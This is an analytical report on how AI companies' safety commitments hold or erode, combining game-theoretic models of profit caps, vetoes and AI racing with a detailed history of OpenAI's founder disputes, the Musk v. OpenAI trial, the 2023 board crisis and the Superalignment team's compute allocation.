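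In the model, nonprofit status also becomes less attractive as profits rise. The founder who values perks at 60 cents on the dollar gives up the equivalent of $400,000 on a profit of $1 million, but $4 billion on a profit of $10 billion. Founders in the model choose a legal form once, at the start. If they could change it later, they would have more reason to try as profits grew, so a limit on profit comes under the most strain when the firm succeeds.

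### Vetoes

Another way to protect a promise is to require more people's consent before anyone can change it. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or group whose agreement is needed for a change. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he argues that policies become more stable as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each group among them becomes more united.

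Suppose a company waits six weeks between testing a model and releasing it, and its chief executive would prefer two. If she decides alone, she cuts the wait to two weeks, and her successor can change it again.

Now suppose a trustee must also agree, and each of them prefers whatever is closest to their own ideal. A trustee whose ideal is five weeks will accept anything between four and six, so the wait can fall no lower than four weeks. A trustee whose ideal is seven weeks will refuse any cut. Adding a director with a veto and an ideal of three weeks changes nothing in either case, because the director would accept every cut that the chief executive and the trustee would both accept. The difference in motives is the safeguard here, because an extra veto protects a rule only if its holder wants something that the existing holders do not.

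Vetoes also preserve bad rules. Tsebelis does not call stability good or bad, since that depends on whether the existing policy is worth keeping. He also points out that deadlock does not always preserve the status quo and may lead to something worse. This is a danger for AI safety rules, which can become outdated even when their wording stays the same. If a rule lists the tests that mattered for the models of 2023, and veto holders cannot agree on new ones, the company will keep running those tests on models with quite different abilities.

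Instead of attacking a rule directly, people can also weaken or take control of the body whose veto protects it. Some democracies, including Denmark, have abolished institutions that could block legislation. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) find that politicians are more likely to weaken or abolish a veto body if it is highly restrictive, unless its make-up consistently matches that of the majority it could block. They also find that parties are more likely to form a coalition if together they control such a body. If companies behave like parliaments in this respect, the trustees who disagree most with management offer the strongest protection but are also the most likely to lose their power or be replaced by management's allies.

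### How competition differs from motive

If motives explain why a company broke a promise, people who faced the same competitors and had the same information should have disagreed about keeping it, and their positions should match what they wanted from AI before the promise became hard to keep. The promise should have weakened when people with other aims gained control. Competition, changed beliefs and personal rivalry can also lead a company to break a promise, but each should leave somewhat different evidence.

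*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

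A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, none of them knows any team's capability, and all have chosen the same safety level s. Each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. It values winning se more than a rival's win, so its expected gain is εse/μ. The reduction also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, they choose complete safety.

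Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

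More teams, more enmity and, less intuitively, more information all raise the risk here. Knowing that it is behind, or that a rival is close, gives a team a reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Enmity depends partly on motive. Someone who wants a cure for cancer has little reason to mind whose AI finds it, while someone who wants wealth, power or national advantage minds a great deal. Competition and motive therefore partly overlap as explanations, even in a model built to study competition.

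But with a small change to the model, a team without enmity may cut its safety too. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1 and neither knows its own or the other's capability. One team cares only about avoiding disaster, and the other takes no precautions. If the careful team chooses complete safety, it never wins and disaster is certain. If it chooses a safety level of s, it wins with probability (1 − s)²/2, so the chance of avoiding disaster is s(1 − s)²/2. That chance is highest when s is one-third, at about 7%. The careful team would therefore give up two-thirds of its safety because it believed its rival was reckless. This is an extreme version of the argument that careful people should be among the leaders in AI. If the team were wrong about its rival, it would be adding danger unnecessarily.

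The model treats each team as a single person, with no staff who might resign and no board that might refuse. It also includes only one race with one winner, whereas real companies release a series of AI systems and can learn from their failures. It can explain why a company comes under pressure to drop a promise, but not why one company drops it while another keeps it.

If competition is the main cause of weakened safety commitments, companies whose leaders want different things should weaken similar promises at about the same time, soon after a rival gains ground. Replacing the leaders should make little difference. A company that has abandoned a rule for itself should still be willing to accept the same rule if it binds all its rivals equally. Someone who wants AI's benefits as soon as possible would oppose the rule whether it applied to one company or to all of them, because either way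 it would delay those benefits.

### How changed beliefs and personal rivalry differ from motive

If changed beliefs explain why a commitment was revised, the people who revised it should be the ones who made it, and they should be able to point to what they learned. They should also loosen rules for dangers that now look smaller and tighten rules for dangers that now look worse, even when tightening is expensive. Someone who only wanted to escape a burden would have no reason to tighten the rules.

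Suppose 20 of the invented company's committed staff stay but come to believe that the rule does less good than they had thought, and now value it at 4. At a cost of 6, 80 of the 100 staff oppose the rule, which is enough to repeal it even under the two-thirds requirement. The rule was also repealed under that requirement when those 20 people resigned. An outsider who saw only the repeal could not tell whether the 20 had resigned or changed their minds, but a list of who still worked there would show which had happened.

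It is hard to tell whether a change of belief was honest, since money can sway people's beliefs without their noticing. It helps to know whether the developers changed their minds before keeping the promise became expensive, and whether well-informed people with nothing to gain found the same evidence convincing.

Personal rivalry is harder to detect, because people seldom admit to it and can nearly always describe a quarrel as a matter of principle. If rivalry is the cause, people are likely to side with those they trust or owe their jobs to, and to argue more about who is in charge than about what the rule requires. Two founders who want the same thing from AI may still each refuse to let the other control it. Once one of them leaves, the quarrel over policy should die down, and the winner may even adopt the loser's proposal. A difference in motives should last longer, because the person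 who left would keep pursuing the same aim elsewhere, even if that required sacrifices.

A commitment's failure can also require several causes at once. Suppose competition raises the cost of the invented company's rule from 3 to 6, and a feud between managers drives out 20 of the committed staff. The rule is then repealed, even though repeal needs a two-thirds majority. It would have survived without the competition, because 55 of the remaining 80 staff would still have backed it, or without the feud, because 40 of the original 100 would have blocked repeal, so neither can be singled out as the real cause.

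## Why did OpenAI's founders split, and what happened to their promises?

OpenAI's leadership split twice in its first five years. Elon Musk left the board in February 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control. Dario and Daniela Amodei left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic with several colleagues. Musk's departure is unusually well documented because his later lawsuit made public years of the founders' emails and parts of Greg Brockman's private journal. Most of the evidence about the Amodeis' departure comes from interviews given years later.

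### The aim the founders shared

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He had in mind a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world but pay its staff like a startup.

A month later he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz oversee the technology and use it "for the good of the world". If it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk answered, "Agree on all". The two men had agreed on a purpose and on who would interpret it, but not on what would happen if the five fell out.

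In November Altman suggested a more precise rule. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would mention the requirement. Musk's reply was about corporate structure. He worried that paying researchers partly in Y Combinator shares would confuse their incentives, and he thought "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", an ordinary company with a charity beside it, was probably better. Musk later sued OpenAI over its for-profit arm, although he had suggested something similar before OpenAI existed.

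OpenAI launched the following month as a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". People who mainly wanted to get rich had better options at the time, and its first researchers gave up a good deal of money to join. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

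Even then the founders stressed different aims, though in 2015 they could pursue them through the same laboratory. Brockman hoped to turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk wanted to beat DeepMind in particular. He wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he objected to what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

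The founders also had private reservations about the openness implied by the company's name. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher recruited from Google, wrote to the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous might use published work to build an unsafe system. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything helped with recruitment for the time being. Musk replied, "Yup". In March Brockman prepared a milder version of this point for *Wired*, and Musk approved that too.

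### Who would control a for-profit OpenAI

By mid-2017 the founders believed they would need far more money than they had. Sutskever argued in July that breakthroughs had historically come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so researchers with faster hardware could discover things that others could not. The next day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed with Musk. Competition explains this shift well, since founders with different aims changed their minds at about the same time because of the cost of keeping up with Google.

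The founders then quarreled over who would be in charge, a dispute that competition does not explain. Brockman and Sutskever proposed a company in which Musk would hold a bare majority and each of them would hold 11%, according to Local News Matters, which covered Brockman's later testimony. In late August they told Zilis that they could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time, but they insisted that no single person could have absolute control of AGI once it existed. Musk called their questions "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

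On 13 September Musk offered a compromise. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. He would appoint four of them, which would give him a quarter of the votes on a board of 16. Each new director, however, would need the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees, voting together, could therefore have kept the board too small to outvote him.

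A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire. But they objected that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that control, yet he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and Musk feared that Demis Hassabis would create one. They asked, in effect, why they should build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

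They also had doubts about Altman. "We don't understand your cost function", they told him, using an engineering term for what a system tries to minimise. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

The two men also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control because their equity seemed good enough. This is the clearest case in the emails of a desire for money weakening a safeguard. The admission is credible because they made it to the people they were bargaining with.

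Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and wanted ten days away to think.

Everyone in this exchange claimed to want AGI kept out of one person's hands. They disagreed about whether that principle applied to Musk, which looks more like rivalry than a difference of purpose, although a desire for power would look much the same from outside. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to his court filings, Musk said he had been burned before by not having full control, and that he needed a majority stake because he wanted $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. It also says he surprised the others by talking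 about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing the company, so it had a strong reason to choose the least flattering details.

### Brockman's journal

The journal line that hurt Brockman most at trial was "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" He wrote it while weighing whether OpenAI should stay a nonprofit, but accounts disagree about when. Local News Matters puts it in August 2017, when Musk was himself negotiating over a for-profit company, so Brockman would have been thinking about his share of a plan that Musk knew about. A November date would look worse, because in late September Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue as a nonprofit. August fits better with the "Honest Thoughts" email, in which the two men confessed that money had been on their minds. On either date, the entry is good evidence that Brockman wanted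 to be rich, but it is no evidence that money was all he wanted. He testified that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile.

OpenAI, which has published longer extracts than Musk's lawyers did, dates Brockman's entries about being honest with Musk to 6 November 2017. He wrote that he and Sutskever "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were running a "b-corp" (their name for a public benefit corporation) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

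Musk's lawyers presented this as a plan to deceive him. OpenAI says Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break, and that he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit. The longer extracts support OpenAI on that point. Brockman's list of options put a b-corp with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something new third. But he also predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Brockman seems to have worried that they were giving Musk a false impression, even if they never lied to him.

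In the same notes, Altman seems only loosely attached to the nonprofit. He told the other two that he cared most about keeping them motivated, and that if they wouldn't be happy in a nonprofit, they should all work out the b-corp. Less than seven weeks earlier, he had told Musk he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

### Musk leaves

Between September 2017 and March 2019 the founders considered at least five ways to pay for their work.

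| Plan | Who would have been in control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit company with Musk as majority owner | Musk, at least at first | Sutskever and Brockman objected, and Musk ended the talks |
| Nonprofit living on donations | The existing board | Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions of dollars |
| Sale of digital tokens to the public, through a for-profit subsidiary | OpenAI | Safety staff raised concerns, and Musk withdrew his support |
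| Merger with Tesla, Musk's car company | Musk | The other founders refused |
| Company with capped profits | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI adopted it a year after Musk left |

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla, suggested that Tesla could serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". Musk passed this on to Sutskever and Brockman as the only path with any hope of matching Google. He left the board the following month, and OpenAI publicly attributed his departure to a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work. That December he wrote that OpenAI had zero chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change.

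Musk was right that OpenAI needed billions of dollars. But the two plans he pressed hardest would both have put him in charge, and a need for money doesn't by itself justify giving one man a majority. The most charitable explanation is that he was paying most of the bills, feared Google, and trusted nobody else to oppose it. Brockman and Sutskever had foreseen that this reasoning might lead to one man controlling OpenAI.

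### The Charter and the profit cap

In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of the company's principles, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. The Charter's most striking promise was that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

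In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, disaster is less likely when there are fewer teams and less enmity between them. Keeping this promise would reduce both. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether a competitor shared its values and how close that competitor was to building AGI. In 2018 nobody was close, so making the promise required no immediate sacrifice. OpenAI has never publicly invoked it.

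OpenAI introduced the profit cap in March 2019, when it announced a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. An early version that Zilis described to Musk in March 2018 set the limit at 50 times the investment. By the launch it was 100 times for the first investors, though OpenAI expected to set lower limits later.

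A cap that high does little to reduce the everyday temptation to cut corners. Unlike the nonprofit founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, OpenAI's investors could keep all the resulting savings until they had made a hundredfold return, which very few startups ever produce. The cap was designed for the unlikely case in which OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history.

OpenAI added other protections that applied from the first day. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and only those without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". This made the Charter, a public statement, closer to a contract, at least between OpenAI and those who signed. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the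 equity if safety required it.

The cap on returns lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and the Charter lost the priority that investors and employees had agreed to in 2019. The promise to stop competing with another developer and assist it has always depended on OpenAI's own judgement of that developer.

### Why the Amodeis left

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, became its research director and led the teams that launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. The usual explanation for his departure is that he and his future Anthropic co-founders were worried about safety. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, in a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima, accept this but say years of quarrels over power and credit also played a part. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies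 and people close to the leaders. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were bitter competitors preparing to go public, so many of these people had a reason to favour one side.

Some of the quarrels were about AI itself. In early 2016, before Amodei joined, he and Brockman argued over who should hear how fast the technology might develop. Brockman wanted to tell every American, while Amodei thought the government should hear about sensitive matters first. The following year Brockman suggested raising money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. If the story is accurate, he feared powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian states before he had a company to promote. But his later views may have influenced how the people who told the story in 2026 remembered it.

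Other quarrels had little to do with how AI should be built. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job. When Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, Daniela Amodei, who co-led it, offered to step down rather than work with him on it. Her brother was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were meeting Barack Obama without telling him, and annoyed that Brockman discussed the Charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than he had. At a meeting in 2020, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting.

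Late that year Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Neither condition was a safety rule, but someone who no longer trusted his chief executive's promises might well want a direct line to the board for safety reasons, so his terms fit either explanation.

The best evidence for the safety explanation is a memo that Hagey and Jin say Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. In it he distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public good" companies, which do safety research and deal with AGI's wider dangers and opportunities. He counted OpenAI among the market companies and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. This is a real difference in priorities, but it is one of degree, and nobody could enforce a particular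 mix in court.

The argument over policy continued after the split, which a purely personal quarrel would not explain, but so did the personal feud. In 2026 Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to colleagues. At a summit in New Delhi that February, he and Altman were the only leaders on stage who would not join hands.

OpenAI's Charter promised to help a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project," and Anthropic is an obvious candidate because Amodei, who runs it, helped write that promise. To keep it, Altman and Brockman would have to declare that Amodei shares their values and then help him succeed. Personal rivalry could stop them from doing so even if all three men sincerely wanted to avoid a dangerous race. Nearly a dozen other employees also left OpenAI with Amodei, and some of them would presumably have defended its promises from inside.

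### Musk v. OpenAI

In October 2022 Musk read that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $20 billion and texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had seen no other way to raise enough capital, and that Musk had turned down its offer of equity. Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and first sued OpenAI in February 2024.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to immediately block OpenAI's planned conversion. According to Fortune (2025), she indicated that the case would depend on whether Musk's early gifts had created a charitable trust. A donor creates such a trust by giving money for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. If Musk's gifts had created one, the founders' 2015 promises would have been legally binding, and he could have asked a court to enforce them.

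The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyers argued that he had attached conditions to the $38 million he gave OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). They cited a 2015 message in which he told Altman that governance was "critical" because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Altman replied weeks later that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk's side claimed that Altman and Brockman then moved the nonprofit's staff and technology into a business, took $13 billion from Microsoft and enriched themselves. Brockman had paid nothing for a stake worth close to $30 billion. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman whether he had given back the $29 billion beyond the $1 billion mentioned in his journal, and Brockman conceded that he had not.

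OpenAI replied that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have control, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its lawyers also argued that his donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported. Musk's side, by contrast, said OpenAI had broken its promise out of greed.

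The emails support OpenAI on the narrow question of "for ever", since Musk himself proposed or discussed for-profit structures in 2015 and 2017. They give less support to its broader record. In 2015 the founders told the public that OpenAI would have no obligation to make money for investors, but within four years it had taken on investors.

Musk's motives looked mixed. Before the trial he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that Altman lose his board seat. Giving up the money suggests he wasn't motivated simply by greed, but a win would have badly damaged xAI's main competitor. Two days before the trial began, Brockman allegedly proposed that both sides drop their claims, and Musk allegedly answered that he and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge kept this exchange from the jury because OpenAI's lawyers had not raised it while Musk was testifying.

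She also stopped both sides from arguing at length about AI safety, telling them the case concerned an alleged breach of trust, not whether AI would harm humanity. But she found it ironic that Musk, who said OpenAI's for-profit structure was dangerous, was building a for-profit company "in the exact space". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified as Musk's expert, said the money at stake in AGI "may lead to safety being a secondary consideration". He agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI.

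On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims. The law gave him three years to sue. Musk said he had realised only in late 2022 that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, which would have put his suit well within the limit. The jurors evidently thought he had known enough to sue well before then. Their view is easy to understand, because Altman emailed him a draft announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, almost five years before his first lawsuit.

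The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not need to decide whether his gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped. Nor did they reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved too badly himself to deserve a remedy. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and insisted that nobody following the case doubted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He was right that the jury never ruled on that accusation, but this also means the verdict does not support it. Legal observers told the Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) that the case still raised major questions about founders' promises.

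Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. His appeal would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. Even if he won on the time limit, another court would probably still have to decide whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding promise.

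## What happened to the nonprofit board's control of OpenAI?

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, a safeguard that did not depend on a donor suing. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

### The directors' power and their reasons

The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, so a majority of the nonprofit's board decided who ran both. Investors had no vote in those decisions, and Microsoft did not have a board seat. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

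At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so removing Altman would have taken five votes. Three members left during the year, which reduced the number needed to four. Altman and Greg Brockman held two of the six remaining seats. The other four belonged to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, who worked on strategy at a Georgetown University research centre; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and the other three could not have removed Altman without him.

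The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. Journalists soon suggested several triggers, including a research breakthrough known as Q* and Altman's efforts to raise money for a chip business. Testimony at the 2026 trial makes a sudden trigger look less likely. *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document alleging a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman.

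Sutskever also said he had discussed Altman's removal "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board made her interim chief executive, and early accounts mostly portrayed her as someone who had to deal with the consequences of a decision by others. In recorded testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person".

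McCauley told the court that the directors worried about Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and warnings from senior staff, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had joined the board believing that its structure could resist pressure from investors, but it could do so only if managers kept the directors informed. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

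Musk's lawyers had good reason to seek out Altman's critics, and Sutskever and Murati have both since founded their own AI companies. But Sutskever still held about $7 billion in OpenAI shares when he testified, so he could have lost a lot of money by damaging the company.

None of this shows that Altman and the directors wanted different things from AI, though the evidence that they distrusted him is much stronger. Distrust mattered for safety because directors who get false information can't tell whether a company is keeping its promises. In 2024 Toner said Altman had misinformed the board about the company's few formal safety processes. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they paid $1,500 an hour, testified that if this was true, no nonprofit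 board should tolerate it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman of his dismissal a few minutes before it took effect. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day along with three senior researchers. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup."

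By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday he went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Fortune (2026) reported that during the crisis he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad". On Sunday night the board appointed a different chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch.

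The directors also considered a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that they had met Anthropic to discuss it. He was "not excited" about the idea, and Dario Amodei turned it down. The board held the talks only because it was running out of options, but they were probably the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a safety-minded rival, as its Charter envisaged.

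On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company. The same day 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might resign and join them unless the board stepped down and reinstated both men. Sutskever signed it too. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) quotes him as saying he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal.

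| Group | What it wanted | What it could threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | A chief executive who would keep them informed | To keep Altman out, since no investor or employee could overrule them |
| Altman and Brockman | Their jobs back and a different board | To rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft |
| Staff who signed | Altman and Brockman reinstated and a different board | To resign together |
| Investors | Altman back and their holdings protected | To let a pending sale of employees' shares, at a company value of $86 billion, fall through |
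| Microsoft | Stable access to the technology it had paid for | To hire the staff and continue the work itself |

Even after Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had three of the four remaining votes. They could legally have refused every demand, but hardly anyone would then have been left to run the company. Staff used the threat to leave, which Hirschman described, to support Altman against the board that was supposed to supervise him.

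The directors won some concessions when they gave in. Altman and Brockman returned without board seats, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI announced that the investigation had found his conduct "did not mandate removal", but it never published a full report. Altman then joined the new board, led by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, in March 2024, less than four months after losing his seat.

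### Why the staff signed

Critics' first explanation is that employees signed the letter for money, and the timing supports this. Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, which would have let employees turn their shares into cash. Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk, and it went ahead after his return. This shows that staff had a financial incentive to sign, but not that they would have behaved differently without it. An obvious test would be to check whether employees with valuable shares were more likely to sign than recent recruits with few, but about 97% of the staff signed, which leaves too few holdouts for a very informative comparison.

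Signing also risked less than a threat to resign usually does. If the board gave in, the signatories would keep their jobs and shares. If it refused, they could go to Microsoft, whose chief technology officer had publicly promised to match their pay. Hardly anyone faced unemployment, though those who moved would have lost the chance of large gains from OpenAI shares.

The evidence of loyalty to Altman and Brockman is stronger for the researchers who quit on Friday, before Microsoft had made any offer, than for the people who signed the employee letter on Monday. By then, refusing to sign would have stood out. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, so some may have signed to protect themselves.

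Some signatories clearly cared about the mission. Sutskever had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News. The trial report *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* quotes him explaining his conduct by saying "I didn't want it to be destroyed". His enormous shareholding would also have given him a reason to want OpenAI to survive. Jan Leike, who led safety research with him, also publicly called on the board to resign. Leike's later conduct, described below, strongly suggests that he thought safety mattered.

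The evidence for distrust of the board is the most direct, because the signatories put it in writing. They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their accusations and had told managers that letting the company collapse would be "consistent with the mission". Nadella, who called the dismissal "amateur city" on the witness stand, also said he "never got clarity" about how Altman had lacked candour.

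The directors had 52 pages of allegations but didn't show them to the staff, perhaps to protect the executives who had supplied the material. An employee who cared only about safety therefore had to choose between a chief executive accused of nothing specific and a board apparently willing to let OpenAI's researchers move to Microsoft, which no nonprofit controlled. Signing the staff letter was reasonable both for that employee and for someone who just wanted to sell shares, so Sunstein's point that people can agree on a rule for different reasons also applies to revolts.

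So the letter is good evidence that a board with complete legal power can still lose control of a company when another employer is willing to hire the company's entire staff, but it does little to show that OpenAI's staff had stopped caring about its mission.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike. The team had four years to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, to be used over those four years.

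The promise was ambiguous even though it included a number, because OpenAI could have delivered the computing power evenly or left most of it to the fourth year. The words "to date" also fixed the amount while the company kept growing. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of what it had in mid-2023 would be 10% of the total a year later and only 2.5% by mid-2026. A company could keep this promise and still devote a shrinking share of its computing power to safety.

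OpenAI reportedly did not deliver even the computing power it had promised the team. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

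Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May. In a message reproduced by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Taken at face value, the message was not a protest. In a deposition quoted in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, he gave a different reason for leaving: "I had a big new vision". Even so, his next company, Safe Superintelligence, is named after the goal of his old team.

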